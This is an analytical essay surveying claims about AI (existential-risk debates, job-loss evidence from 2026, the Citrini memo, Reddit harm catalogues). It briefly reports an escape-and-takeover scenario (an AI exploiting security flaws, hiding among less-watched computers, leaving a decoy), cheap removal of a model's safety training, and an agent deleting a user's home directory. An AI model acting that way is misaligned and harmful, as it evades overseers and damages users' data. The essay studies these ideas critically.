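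Field also reports that the least worried experts knew the least about safety research. Of all respondents, 63% had never heard of instrumental convergence or knew only the name. People who are already worried have more reason to read about safety research, so the finding doesn't show that reading about it makes experts worry more. The sample is also weak, because only about 10% of the experts Field emailed replied and most of the safety researchers came from a single fellowship programme.

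### How *Why They Disagree* takes an argument apart

Koçak and colleagues wanted to know whether people who disagree about AI differ over facts, predictions or values. They transcribed or downloaded nearly all of the podcast's first 493 episodes, then used language models to summarise what each guest said about AI's risks and effects. The models then extracted "reasoning chains" from the summaries. Each chain consists of a conclusion and the premises that support it.

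Every premise gets one of five labels:

- a fact about the present or past ("no complex software has stayed free of bugs forever")
- a forecast ("superintelligence will emerge gradually")
- a causal claim ("gradual progress gives developers time to add safeguards")
- a definition ("a claim that nobody can test is not science")
- an evaluation ("human extinction is unacceptable")

The models also record how premises connect. Some work only in combination, some lead to others, and some are evaluations of others. The models also include premises that speakers left unstated but that an argument needs to make sense. The arguments for 76% of the 1,943 conclusions had at least one such premise. Speakers left evaluations unstated most often, presumably because they thought them too obvious to mention.

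Two models, DeepSeek and Claude, did each task independently, and a third, GPT-4.1, compared their answers with the source and made the final decision. Two doctoral students checked 200 of the resulting chains and accepted 196 without reservation. They had been less satisfied with an earlier version. Their check covered only the extraction of arguments, not the later sorting of disagreements.

Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 99%, makes one of the clearest arguments that superintelligence cannot be controlled permanently. He compares such control to a perpetual motion machine, which is impossible, and calls it a "perpetual safety machine". The most complex software ever written would have to stay free of bugs for a hundred years or more, while it modified itself and malicious people interfered with it. Formal verification, the mathematical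 checking of software, can never give complete certainty, he says. Because an existential risk allows no second chance, he concludes that nobody can guarantee permanent safety.

That conclusion falls under the control claim, and it doesn't show that failure is likely. Most bridges stand, even though nobody can guarantee that a bridge will never fall. Yampolskiy needs his premise about second chances to show that the lack of a guarantee is alarming, because people can tolerate a small chance of failure when they can repair the damage.

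Yann LeCun, a pioneer of modern AI who puts the risk at effectively zero, expects superintelligence to emerge gradually, with developers building systems as smart as a cat first and adding guardrails as they go. He compares this to jet engines, which engineers made safe by refining them for decades without a general theory of safety. He also expects many groups to build AI at once, so good systems can counter rogue ones, much as a spam filter blocks unwanted mail.

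To compare two chains, the models look for pairs of premises that can't both be true. They then separate "root" disagreements from those that would disappear if the speakers settled a root. LeCun and Yampolskiy had seven disagreements but only three roots:

- whether AI's abilities will grow slowly enough for safeguards to keep up
- whether good AIs could make a failure recoverable
- whether the history of countermeasures to new technology applies to a disaster that nobody survives

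The quarrel over jet engines and perpetual motion was a consequence of the first. Both men regard extinction as unacceptable.

Marc Andreessen and Eliezer Yudkowsky disagree mainly about what counts as an argument. Andreessen calls the fear of AI unfalsifiable speculation. He also calls it contradictory, because the imagined AI is smart enough to destroy the world yet stupid enough to follow a badly worded instruction. Yudkowsky describes a specific sequence of events in which an AI discovers security flaws, reaches the internet, moves to computers that people watch less closely, leaves a decoy behind and improves itself until it can kill everyone. Researchers can test the early steps on existing systems, but nobody can safely test the last one, so Andreessen's objection that the fear is unfalsifiable still applies to the most important part of the story.

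Koçak and colleagues then compared every optimistic conclusion with every pessimistic one in three debates, leaving out pairs from the same speaker. They counted a pair as a real conflict only if one person couldn't consistently hold both conclusions.

| | Existential risk | Jobs | Human relationships |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conclusions | 209 | 120 | 98 |
| Optimistic | 87 | 66 | 36 |
| Pessimistic | 106 | 36 | 29 |
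| Neutral | 16 | 18 | 33 |
| Opposed pairs in real conflict | 82.0% | 36.9% | 25.7% |
| Roots about present or past facts | 19.0% | 7.5% | 6.9% |
| Roots about forecasts | 25.7% | 47.8% | 10.7% |
| Roots about causes | 40.1% | 37.8% | 42.3% |
| Roots about definitions | 4.0% | 0.2% | 10.4% |
| Roots about values | 11.1% | 6.7% | 29.6% |

Existential risk divided the guests most sharply. Few of their conclusions were neutral, and optimists and pessimists usually contradicted each other directly. Nearly two-thirds of the root disagreements concerned causes or forecasts. Factual premises made up an average of 38.6% of what the two sides said, but only 19.0% of the root disagreements. Values also accounted for fewer root disagreements than their share of the premises would suggest.

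In the debate about human relationships, which covers subjects such as AI companions, values were by contrast the root of almost 30% of disagreements, because people who agree that a chatbot reduces loneliness may still disagree about whether its company is worth having. However, the sample is small, and the excess of value disputes over chance was not statistically significant.

These results count against the common belief that optimists and "doomers" simply have different values. They are less conclusive about how much the two sides disagree on facts. The method records a factual disagreement only when two speakers make incompatible claims about the same thing, so it can miss cases where they rely on entirely different evidence, such as when one cites jet engines and the other cites software bugs. Some of the disagreements it does label factual also can't be settled by looking something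 up. LeCun and Yampolskiy, for example, disagree about whether past countermeasures are a good guide to extinction, which is a judgment about an analogy.

A method based on transcripts could miss a clash of values that nobody states. Koçak and colleagues reply that their method recovers unstated values, and that an earlier project reached a similar conclusion after bringing opposing experts together for months of discussion. That project produced little agreement, so describing the dispute well may not do much to resolve it. The description still suggests what could help. People can check forecasts against later events and test some causal claims with experiments, but when they want different things they have to bargain.

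### Do the warnings rest on unsupported assumptions?

In *AI going rogue?*, Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) surveyed peer-reviewed work on existential risk from AI to test whether academics argue more carefully than podcast guests. They searched two large academic databases in September 2024, found 233 results and kept 81 papers after removing duplicates and irrelevant work. At least two of the three reviewers read each paper.

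Bareis and colleagues criticise how papers discuss the threat from AI. Many papers compare AI with people as though the two were rivals, and a considerable proportion associate loss of control with consciousness, sentience or self-awareness without explaining how a machine would acquire them. Other papers calculate probabilities for events that have no precedent. One puts the chance of AGI "within the next few years" at 5% and assumes that it will threaten humanity's existence from the moment it exists. Bareis and colleagues say that such figures make guesses look precise and make the people who produce them look like "experts" on the future.

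Their other main criticism is that almost none of the papers discuss the material conditions AI depends on, such as chips, electricity, money and politics. The papers instead present AI as an independent agent whose abilities keep growing. A rare exception is the philosopher David Thorstad, who argues that hardware limits and falling research productivity will slow any runaway improvement. The review concludes that the predicted disasters are speculative "wishful worries" and that policymakers should not give them priority. The review also suggests that companies may be using the out-of-control story to win attention, which repeats the marketing charge.

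The argument that AI threatens humanity doesn't depend on AI being conscious. The two premises in *AI Survival Stories* concern power and destruction, and neither refers to an inner life. Instrumental convergence would apply to any system that plans effectively, whether or not it feels anything. Four podcast guests said that a superintelligent AI need not be conscious or resemble a human mind. Including sentience, as some papers do, makes the argument harder to defend, and refuting that version doesn't refute the simpler one.

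Defenders also reject the choice between present and future dangers. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) replies to a *Nature* editorial that urged people to stop talking about an AI doomsday. It argues that society should care about both kinds of danger, since responsible regulation has to deal with both. Critch and Tsimerman wrote out their scenarios to answer the "but how?" question that they say constantly arises in policy debates. A detailed scenario shows that a disaster is conceivable, but adding details doesn't make the scenario more probable.

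The criticism about material conditions is harder to answer. Anyone who says that nobody could stop an AI needs to explain who owns the data centres and why the owners couldn't cut the power. Some people have tried to explain this, including Yudkowsky in his escape story, but Bareis and colleagues are right that a smooth upward curve of ability doesn't explain it.

The review has weaknesses too. It reports how common each fault is in words such as "many" and "considerable" instead of counts, so readers can't tell whether a fault affects 20 of the papers or 60. It also excludes blogs, books and commentaries, although it acknowledges that much of the debate takes place there. And the lack of good evidence that AI will escape control doesn't make that outcome unlikely.

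### LessWrong turns towards present dangers

Much of that unreviewed debate takes place on LessWrong, a forum founded by Yudkowsky where people have discussed the dangers of AI for well over a decade. Researchers examined 884 posts there from the year before and the year after ChatGPT's release. They read a small selection closely and distinguished two ways of writing about risk. In "abstract" posts, writers reason about future superintelligence, as in the story of the paperclip maximiser. In "tangible" posts, they discuss what people could do with existing systems, such as writing malware.

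They then wrote 32 typical sentences of each kind and used a program to measure which set each post resembled more. The share of tangible posts rose from 28.5% before ChatGPT to 39.5% after it, and a smaller rise followed the release of GPT-4 in March 2023. The program's classifications matched the researchers' joint verdict on 85% of 40 test posts. Many posts mixed the two kinds, so the researchers also tried more cautious measures, which showed the same trend.

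The abstract posts mostly described the AI itself as the source of danger, while the tangible ones focused on people. One tangible post reported that its writers had spent less than $200 removing the safety training from a freely available model, which would then follow harmful instructions. The danger in that case came from the model's obedience. The forum's discussion therefore shifted somewhat from the claim that AI cannot be controlled towards the claim that it threatens humanity even if it can be.

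The forum shifted only partly, since about 60% of posts were still mainly abstract. Most authors wrote posts of both kinds, so the forum did not split into camps. Comparing posts from before and after ChatGPT's release can't prove that it caused the change, though it probably had some influence as the first AI system that everyone could try. The posts end in November 2023, so they can't show how the forum reacted to the far more capable agents of 2026.

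### How well can people control current systems?

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* synthesises scientific evidence for policymakers. According to Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*, it finds that AI systems still fail unpredictably and that no combination of current methods eliminates these failures. Agents make the problem worse because they work with less supervision than chatbots, which gives people less opportunity to intervene before a failure causes harm. heise online's *AI Safety Report 2026* adds that systems have become better at operating on their own and that the risk of losing control of them remains.

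This supports a modest form of the control claim, that people can't reliably make today's systems behave as intended and may notice a failure too late. It doesn't establish the stronger form, that an AI could defeat a determined effort to shut it down. For example, an agent might delete the wrong files while its user is at lunch, but the user can still switch it off.

The picture also dates from early 2026, and AI agents have improved quickly since then, as the rise in the Remote Labor Index shows. The report considered it possible that progress up to 2030 would slow, continue at its current rate or accelerate dramatically, according to an Australian government summary, the Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *International AI safety report 2026*. In July 2026, Singapore AISI's *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* listed the assessment of loss-of-control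 risk among the subjects that need more research. Testers are still working out how to measure the danger, which LeCun puts at zero and Yampolskiy at 99%.

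## What do people mean when they say AI will take jobs?

Job losses leave records, some of which economists can check every month, whereas no record can show whether AI will destroy humanity. There are at least five versions of the claim that AI will take jobs, and the evidence economists should look for depends on which one they are testing.

"It took my job" is a claim about one past event. The best evidence for it is what happened to the work afterwards. If software now does that work, the claim is right. If colleagues took it over, or the firm was shrinking anyway, the employer may have cut the job for other reasons and blamed AI.

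"It will take my occupation" is a forecast about everyone in a line of work, such as translators. For it to come true, employment in that occupation would have to fall further than in similar occupations that AI affects less, and for reasons other than a temporary slump.

"It will end the need for human work" is a much stronger claim. Establishing it would require evidence that displaced people can't find paid work anywhere, including in occupations that don't exist yet. A collapse in translation jobs wouldn't be enough, because translators might find other work.

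The claim "It will make my job worse" is about people who stay employed. Evidence for it would be changes in their pay, workload and freedom to decide how they work. It could be true even if employment rises.

The usual counterclaim is that AI won't replace you, but a person using AI will. People offer this as reassurance, although it still implies that someone will lose a job. To test the claim, researchers would have to compare AI users with non-users in the same occupation and account for the possibility that early users were already more capable.

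### Fear and adoption on 72 Reddit forums

In *AI as a threat?* (2025), Nu Thuy Duong Ton of Central European University analysed posts written between 2009 and 2024 on 72 Reddit forums for particular professions. The professions ranged from actuaries, who calculate insurance risks, to firefighters. They differed in salary, skills, degree requirements and AI exposure, an estimate of how much of their work AI could do or help with.

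Ton found that many people worried about losing their jobs to AI, but that professionals also increasingly used it at work, praised it for making them more productive and were generally willing to adapt. These reactions are compatible, since a translator who finishes in half the time with AI has good reason both to use it and to wonder how many translators the agency will need.

People in professions that rely heavily on mathematics and problem-solving expressed less concern about displacement, while those in professions centred on teaching and selling talked more about ways to use AI. Ton also found that ChatGPT's release affected the discussion, using the synthetic control method, which combines comparison cases to estimate what would have happened without the release.

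The posts end in 2024, before AI systems began solving famous mathematical problems, so the confidence of the mathematical professions may not have lasted. Forum posts also can't show whether the fears came true, and people who have left a profession may stop posting in its forum. Still, *ECHO*, a Princeton project, reached a similar conclusion with different material. It covers more than 6.5 million posts and 56 million comments from 20 Reddit communities of creative workers, professionals and educators. It found workers adapting by using AI tools or moving into new roles, as well as workers AI had displaced.

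Most of the labour studies below depend on measures of AI exposure, which is hard to pin down. *Helping People Choose Careers in the Age of AI* (2026) compares seven sets of exposure predictions and finds that they differ markedly because researchers made different assumptions. High exposure also doesn't necessarily reduce demand for workers. For example, bank teller jobs expanded in branches with cash machines, although the tellers had to learn different skills.

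### How the Citrini scenario went viral

On 22 February 2026, Citrini Research, a small firm that publishes a popular finance newsletter, released "The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis". The report turned a general worry about jobs into a story with a date and precise numbers. The firm's founder, James van Geelen, wrote it with the investor Alap Shah as a memo from June 2028 looking back on a crash.

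In the memo, AI improves and companies lay off office workers, who then spend less. Companies under pressure adopt more AI, which leads to more layoffs. Borrowers default on mortgages and private-equity loans, and unemployment reaches 10.2%. According to Reuters' *Skittish investors spooked as dystopian AI outlooks go viral* (2026), Shah called this "a negative feedback loop with no natural brake". The economy crashes because AI works, unlike in the usual bubble story, where investors lose their money because AI disappoints.

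The memo soon received 24.4 million views on X, ForkLog reported. It followed an even more popular essay by Matt Shumer, who runs an AI company, which had 85 million views according to Fortune (2026). Shumer compared the moment to February 2020, just before the pandemic reached an unprepared American public. He also included the counterclaim, telling workers that their biggest advantage would be to understand AI and adapt to it early.

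On Monday 23 February the Dow Jones index of large American companies fell more than 800 points. DePorre (2026), a market columnist, called the memo the main reason for the selling. However, President Trump had announced over the weekend that he would raise his global tariff to 15%, and TheStreet Pro observed that the financial media spent most of the day blaming tariffs. Software shares had also been falling since October.

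The drop in the share prices of companies the memo named is better evidence of its influence than the fall in the whole market. The Independent's *Doomsday AI report goes viral* (2026) lists American Express, KKR and Blackstone among these companies. DoorDash, which the memo called a "poster child" for the coming disruption, fell 6.6%, and a tariff seems unlikely to explain so large a drop for a food-delivery app. Bloomberg's *Wall Street Doesn’t Know What to Think About AI Anymore* (2026) gives the most careful description, calling the memo fiction and treating it as only a possible, partial cause of the dip.

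Critics also questioned the authors' motives. The flyingpenguin blog post *Citrini AI Bear Porn is a Lesson in Helplessness* alleges that Shah's hedge fund held short positions (bets that a share price will fall) in companies the memo named, and that after the market moved, Citrini edited its website to play down the fund's part in writing the memo. The Independent confirms that Shah co-wrote the memo and is known for running an AI-focused investment fund, so he had a financial interest in the subject. Neither The Independent nor Reuters reported the short positions or the edit, which remain allegations.

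If the fund did hold short positions, readers should have known about them. Short positions wouldn't make the scenario wrong, since investors also bet on things they sincerely expect. Van Geelen said he would never have released the memo for free if he had known it could move the market, according to gmt8press' *The founder of Citrini expressed shock over its AI prediction* (2026).

The economic objection matters more. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Citadel Securities demolishes viral AI doomsday essay*, reports that the trading firm accused the memo of ignoring macroeconomic fundamentals. Nick Ferres, an investment manager quoted by Reuters, took the memo "seriously, not literally" and accepted the criticism that it underplayed the economy's ability to adapt. The wages that companies save go to shareholders, to customers through lower prices, or to the firms that sell AI. Whether the loop slows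 depends on how much of this money people spend and how soon.

The blog's other complaint is that the loop seems to run by itself, even though people decide each step. Boards vote to cut staff, banks keep lending against incomes they know are at risk, and legislators decline to help. Most narratives about layoffs include someone to blame, but this one does not. That may have made it more frightening, because readers had nobody to argue with or vote out.

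The authors said they were describing a scenario, not making a prediction. Readers could check payroll data to see whether the scenario had begun.

### What the labour data of 2026 show

Three studies from the second half of 2026 examine whether young people are losing out in occupations exposed to AI. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) covers the United States, using records from the payroll company ADP on 3.5 to 5 million employees a month. *Generative AI* (Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues, 2026) covers France and was done for the country's central bank, the Banque de France. The third study, by Statistics Canada, is the subject of MoneySense's *Little evidence AI is to blame for decline in youth hiring*.

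| | United States (August) | France (October) | Canada (November) |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the study compares | Employment of people aged 22–25 | Permanent hires of people aged 21–29 | Hiring of young people |
| More exposed occupations | Down about 11% | Down 28.3% | Down |
| Less exposed occupations | Up about 10% | Down 7.5% | Also down |
| Finding on AI and jobs overall | No widespread displacement | No significant difference in headcount at firms that use AI intensively | No broad evidence that AI substantially cut hiring |

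The American study became known for a 19% gap between young workers in more exposed and less exposed occupations. For every 100 young workers in November 2022, there were about 89 in June 2026 in the more exposed occupations and about 110 in the less exposed ones, and 89 is 19% less than 110. Nearly half of that gap comes from growth in the less exposed occupations, so it would be wrong to say that AI has eliminated 19% of young people's jobs.

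The gap is growing, but more slowly than the headlines suggest. Earlier versions of the study reported 13% and then 16%, using a statistical model that adjusted for changes at each firm. The 19% figure comes from a simpler calculation, which would have given 15% a year earlier.

The gap among young workers arose mainly because employers hired fewer of them. Young workers' departures fell in the most exposed occupations, at least as much as in the least exposed ones, whereas a wave of dismissals would have increased departures in the most exposed occupations. Older workers in the exposed occupations showed no comparable gap.

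Brynjolfsson and colleagues do not claim to have shown that AI is causing the gap between exposed and unexposed occupations. AI is a plausible cause because the gap kept widening long after interest rates peaked, persists when technology firms are excluded, and is concentrated in occupations where people use AI to automate tasks rather than to assist their own work. But the two groups had already diverged at times before ChatGPT, and national surveys show a smaller gap than the ADP records do.

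Education is the biggest complication. Without adjustments, young workers' employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations fell about 18 percentage points relative to the least exposed fifth. Adjusting for the share of graduates in each occupation halves this to about 9 points. Adjusting for interest rates and remote work as well reduces it to 8 points, which is no longer statistically distinguishable from zero. The data can't show whether something other than AI hurt graduate jobs or whether AI is especially good at what graduates learn, in which case the adjustment removes part of its real effect.

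The French results look similar. Le Monde Informatique's *IA générative* reports that exposed occupations were hiring about 75,000 fewer people aged 21 to 29 on permanent contracts each year, and that interpreters, translators and journalists were among the most exposed. Journal du Net's *Les embauches en CDI des jeunes actifs reculent dans les métiers exposés* (2026) reports that the gap shrinks with age and that the study covered more than 1,500 occupations. Exposure was based on a language model's estimates of how far AI could perform the tasks in each occupation.

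Within a day of the study's publication, headlines were misstating that number. *Alerte sur l'emploi des jeunes* (Rahmoune, 2026) said in its headline that AI had "destroyed" 75,000 permanent jobs a year, and *L'IA vole 75 000 emplois par an aux jeunes diplômés* (Delacroix, 2026) said AI was stealing them from young graduates. Both headlines treat a correlation as proof of a cause and confuse hires with jobs. Permanent contracts held by young people in the exposed occupations also ended 23% less often. If a firm of 100 used to lose and replace ten people a year and now loses and replaces seven, it still has 100 jobs but three fewer openings a year for newcomers.

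Canada is a useful check on both studies because hiring there weakened more broadly. In November, Head Topics reported in *StatCan study finds little evidence AI is driving youth hiring decline* that hiring of young people also fell in jobs with little exposure to AI. An analyst who looked only at exposed jobs could easily have blamed AI for the whole decline in hiring. *The Weakest Link* attributes more than 89% of the recent rise in Canadian youth unemployment to weak hiring and very little to job losses.

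An earlier paper from the agency, *Canadian employment trends in the era of generative artificial intelligence* (Mehdi and Frenette, 2026), found that employment generally grew up to December 2025, regardless of an occupation's exposure to AI. Mehdi and Frenette could not tell whether recent trends came from AI, the aftermath of the pandemic, population changes or trade tensions with the United States. The Bank of Canada, however, found that unemployed people from highly exposed occupations increasingly struggle to find work. That doesn't contradict the agency's findings, because AI could be making the search harder for some people without causing most of the decline.

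### Which versions of the claim hold up

The data fit the claim that AI stopped someone from getting a job, which people seldom post. Someone who loses a job knows it, but job seekers aren't told when a company decides not to create a vacancy. Even this claim has only partial support, because the American and French studies establish a pattern but not its cause.

The claim "It took my job" is certainly true of some people. *Payrolls to Prompts* (2026) found firms replacing labour with AI at a twentieth of the cost or less, though it notes that total employment needn't fall, since demand for people who deploy and maintain AI could grow faster. The French Treasury's *Artificial Intelligence and Its Effects on Employment* (2026) reports that the first redundancies blamed on AI are concentrated in exposed industries such as finance and computing, but that AI is sometimes a pretext for layoffs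 made for other reasons. The payroll records therefore don't support the claim of a general wave of AI dismissals, and they can't establish whether AI caused a particular person's dismissal.

The evidence so far on the claim "it will take my occupation" is about getting into an occupation. Total American employment in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI grew by about 4%, compared with 6% overall. Even among young workers, employment rose in about 30% of these occupations. A novice programmer has more reason to worry than an experienced one, but an occupation that stops training novices will eventually run short of experienced people, unless AI can replace them too.

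The data are evidence against the claim that AI has already ended the need for human work, but they can't refute a forecast that it will. DG Trésor notes that new jobs made up for lost ones in earlier technological revolutions. That record is less reassuring if AI can also learn the new jobs, which a loom or a cash machine could not. Rising Remote Labor Index scores make that possibility harder to dismiss than it was in 2025, at least for non-physical work.

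Employment figures are almost no help in judging whether AI makes jobs worse. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found little sign that base pay had adjusted, but base pay excludes bonuses, and payroll records don't show whether someone now spends the day correcting a chatbot's output. To find out, researchers would need to follow the same workers before and after their employer introduced AI.

These studies also leave the counterclaim about people who use AI largely untested, because they measure occupations rather than individual workers. Employment was flat or rising where people mainly used AI to assist their own work, especially for experienced workers, so the claim may be right about them. Learning to use AI may well improve a young applicant's chances against other applicants. But if a company hires three people instead of ten, seven will still be turned away, even if all ten use AI well.

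## How is a catalogue of claims built up from the posts themselves?

Researchers can build a catalogue of claims about AI bottom-up, deriving the categories from the posts instead of choosing them beforehand. This lets them find claims they would miss if they searched only for ones they already knew. They still have to decide which posts to collect and what to look for in them, and those decisions affect the catalogue too.

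The Reddit study of AI harms by Rowe and colleagues is the most complete recent example. They used a language model, Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite, for most of the reading.

### From 5.7 million posts to 47 kinds of harm

The process is easiest to understand by following one post through it. The earlier invented complaint about a chatbot that can't read an order number has only 33 words, and the study ignored posts of fewer than 50, so here is a longer version:

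> Our company sacked half the support team in March and bought a chatbot that can't read an order number. I spend my evenings redoing its replies. Management fell for a sales pitch about AGI and we're suffering for it. If AI is going to take every office job, I don't know what I'm going to tell my kids.

Rowe and colleagues first hand-picked 90 Reddit forums, including r/AIDangers, r/Replika and r/legaladvice. They labelled 124 posts from these forums to define what counts as an AI harm. They then wrote the definition into a prompt and ran it on a sample of posts from all of Reddit's active forums in May and June 2026. For the study, they used the 1,000 forums with the highest share of harm posts.

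Ranking forums by share favours those devoted to AI. A huge general forum could contain thousands of complaints about AI and still be left out, because they would be a tiny part of what its members write. The ranking also reflects Reddit as it was in mid-2026, although the team then collected posts dating back to January 2025. If people complained about a product on its own forum in 2025 and left when the company withdrew it, the study could have missed their complaints.

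Suppose the invented post appeared in one of the 1,000 forums. It would be among the 5.7 million posts the model checked for AI harm, and it would pass because it mentions a chatbot and describes what the chatbot did to the writer's job. About 575,000 posts, or one in ten, passed. The team had labelled another 310 posts to improve the prompt, which included an instruction to reject general complaints about "bots" or locked accounts. They still preferred letting in doubtful posts to losing unusual ones, so a fair number of irrelevant posts got through.

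The study left out comments because the team's copy of Reddit contained only some of them. This may not matter much for a catalogue of harms, but it would for a catalogue of claims, because people often use the comments to say that a post is wrong.

Next, the model answered six questions about each post from a codebook:

- Who suffers the harm?
- Who is using the AI tool?
- What does the author want from the post, such as advice or a debate?
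- How severe does the author seem to think the harm is?
- What type of data does the author mention, if any?
- Which ability of the AI is involved?

The answers for the invented post might be "the author", "the employer", "to raise awareness", "high", "customer records" and "conversation". The team based the codebook on earlier ones and on databases of AI incidents. They tried it on 200 posts, looked for mistakes and revised it, and went through this cycle three times.

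The model then wrote a two- or three-sentence summary from the post and its codes. For this post, it might write: "An employer replaced half of a support team with a chatbot that makes basic errors. The author has to correct its replies, blames managers for believing exaggerated claims, and fears for the future of office work."

The model extracted short "concepts" from each summary, such as "API token leaks" and "sycophancy and excessive agreement". The invented post might yield five: support staff layoffs, chatbot errors, unpaid correction of AI output, exaggerated sales claims, and fear of job loss. Rowe and colleagues report an average of 4.89 concepts per post and a total of 1.6 million, but 575,000 posts at that average would produce 2.8 million. The total probably comes from a separate run on 12 months of data, whose 326,745 posts would produce about 1.6 million concepts at the same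 average.

Many of the concepts were near-duplicates, such as "support staff layoffs" and "customer service job cuts". The model merged them in batches of 200, repeating the process until about 43,000 remained. The researchers ranked these by the number of posts behind each one and gave the top 20,000 to the model in a single prompt. They asked for a "granular, comprehensive and actionable" hierarchy of two levels, with two to eight subcategories in each category. Each definition had to state what causes the harm, how it affects people, and what distinguishes the subcategory from neighbouring ones.

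The 23,000 rarest concepts therefore did not influence the categories. This is a drawback in a method meant to detect new harms, because new harms are rare at first.

Finally, the model used the full text of every post to assign it to the finished categories, so a detail missing from the summary could still affect its labels. The model was supposed to assign a subcategory only if it described a core aspect of the post and the model was at least 70% certain. A post could have several labels. The invented post would probably get "Macroeconomic Job Displacement and Livelihood Loss", "Misleading AI Capabilities and Vendor Hype" and "Workflow Friction and Operational Disruption", and perhaps a label for anxiety too.

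Running the model cost about $3,515, or 61 cents per thousand posts collected. The paper's own figure of 32 cents seems to come from dividing the cost by the number of requests to the model, and most of the harm posts needed several requests. Three-quarters of the money went on the first filter, which required the model to read all 5.7 million posts. Extracting the concepts cost $39, and creating the final catalogue and assigning posts to it cost $127. These figures exclude the time the researchers spent labelling samples and rewriting prompts.

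### What the Reddit catalogue contains

The catalogue has 12 categories and 47 subcategories, with names shortened here.

| Category | Subcategories |
|---|---|
| Hallucinations and inaccuracies | Calculation errors; faulty code; invented facts; ignored instructions |
| Bias and unfairness | Demographic discrimination; automated hiring; gig-work algorithms; recommender systems |
| Autonomous agents and devices | Self-driving vehicles; runaway agents; smart devices and robots; failed tool use |
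| Cybersecurity | AI-assisted malware; leaked passwords and keys; prompt injection and jailbreaks; insecure third-party software |
| Financial harm | Fraud and impersonation; job displacement; predatory lending; unexpected bills |
| Intellectual property | Copied artistic styles; use of copyrighted code and data; plagiarism |
| Misleading content | Deepfakes; vendor hype; political disinformation; unlabelled AI "slop" |
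| Platform governance | No human to appeal to; over-censorship; sudden policy changes; wrongful bans |
| Privacy | Leaked personal data; leaked business data; training on data without consent; surveillance |
| Psychological distress | Dependency; anxiety and existential distress; grief for lost AI companions; mental health crises |
| Technical failures | Forgotten context; outages; bugs and crashes; updates that break things |
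| User frustration | Giving up on a product; minor annoyances; paywalls; disrupted work |

The hype and jobs claims fit here under vendor hype and job displacement. The control claim appears in a small, practical form as runaway agents. Rowe and colleagues describe one post in which the user came back to find that an agent had deleted their entire home directory.

The threat claim has no subcategory of its own. The nearest is "AI-Induced Anxiety and Existential Distress", which covers both people upset by stories of existential threat and people worried about their careers. Counting its posts would show how many people were anxious, but not whether they feared extinction or losing their jobs.

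Rowe and colleagues say they built the hierarchy entirely bottom-up, without starting from any earlier list of AI harms. This is true of the prompt that created the categories. But the model extracted its concepts from summaries it had written using a codebook, which the team had based partly on existing lists of harms. Those lists could therefore have somewhat influenced the categories.

The model's own tendencies probably influenced the catalogue too. Eleven of the 12 categories have four subcategories and the other has three, although the prompt allowed two to eight. The problems people have with AI are unlikely to divide so evenly. Rowe and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell how a team of human readers would have drawn the boundaries, and they suggest comparing the catalogues that different models and prompts produce from the same posts. Until someone does that, the individual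 harms are more trustworthy than their grouping.

### How it compares with a catalogue by experts

To see what their method had missed, the team compared its results with the AI Risk Repository from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), which experts compiled from existing literature. The repository has 24 entries under seven headings. Two researchers independently judged whether the Reddit catalogue covered each entry, then settled their disagreements. They found that the catalogue covered 13 entries fully, eight partly and three not at all.

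The three missing entries are the concentration of power, environmental harm, and the welfare and rights of AI systems. Reddit users write about these subjects, but too rarely for any to get a category. More than 70% of the posts concerned harm to their authors, and it is hard for one person to trace a drought or a monopoly to a particular chatbot.

The entries closest to the four public claims show how loose a match could be.

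| MIT entry | Closest subjects in the Reddit catalogue | Judgement |
|---|---|---|
| AI pursuing its own goals in conflict with human goals or values | Ignored instructions; runaway agents | Partly covered |
| AI possessing dangerous capabilities | Cybersecurity; malware; misleading content; disinformation | Partly covered |
| Cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm | Malware; prompt injection and jailbreaks | Partly covered |
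| Loss of human agency and autonomy | Runaway agents; dependency; no human to appeal to | Partly covered |
| Competitive dynamics | Vendor hype | Partly covered |
| Increased inequality and decline in employment quality | Job displacement; automated hiring; gig-work algorithms | Covered |

"Partly covered" seems generous. A chatbot that ignores a request for bullet points fails to do what a person wants only in a very weak sense, and people who fear that AI will pursue its own goals are worried about something quite different. The Reddit catalogue is a poor guide to what people say about the threat claim, partly because the filter rejected calm predictions of disaster.

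The comparison also showed gaps in MIT's repository, which has no specific entry for pay algorithms that treat gig workers unfairly, for the burden on staff whose employers adopt AI too early, or for grief when a company discontinues an AI companion. The repository has one entry for privacy, while the Reddit catalogue has four subcategories. The subcategories are useful because a patient whose doctor records appointments with AI has a different complaint from an artist whose pictures a company used for training, and a company would need different measures to address each complaint.

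Rowe and colleagues conclude that their method reliably finds all the well-documented harms that arise when people interact with AI. This is reasonable for harms users can notice themselves, but it doesn't show that the method would capture what the public says about extinction or the electricity that data centres use.

### Reading by hand

A single reader can also build a catalogue without a language model. In *Narrating Artificial Intelligence (AI) in 2023*, Tins studied Estonians' talk about AI the way a folklorist might study tales about the devil. Tins used 22 comment threads from May 2023, 15 from September, and a few older texts for comparison. They came from a news portal, a Facebook group for people interested in AI, several Telegram groups and a technology forum. Tins sorted the stories into six types by plot and character.

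| Type | An example from the comments |
|---|---|
| AI does tedious work for people | A head of department leaves the monthly rota to AI |
| AI is diabolical | AI is manipulating people into a nuclear war |
| Humans have qualities that AI lacks | Washing machines may "think", but that isn't intelligence |
| AI has qualities that humans lack | ChatGPT stays polite when people online are rude |
| AI is fascinating and wonderful | Discrimination against robots will have to end someday |
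| AI is a joke | ChatGPT apologises like a former prime minister known for bringing cakes to say sorry |

Tins stopped collecting data when the same subjects and patterns kept coming back, a point researchers call saturation. This is a sensible way to find the common types, but it may miss rare ones. Tins calls the data representative, and they may well represent the range of stories Estonians told, but 37 threads are too few to show how common each type was. Tins also couldn't always tell which comments came from bots.

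Human readers have the clearest advantage with allusions. One commenter compared AI to the Kratt, a creature in Estonian folklore that steals treasure for its master, and added that the Kratt would kill a farmer who gave it no stealing to do. A human reader can recognize this as a version of the control claim, but a program that sorts posts by vocabulary might classify it as a post about farming.

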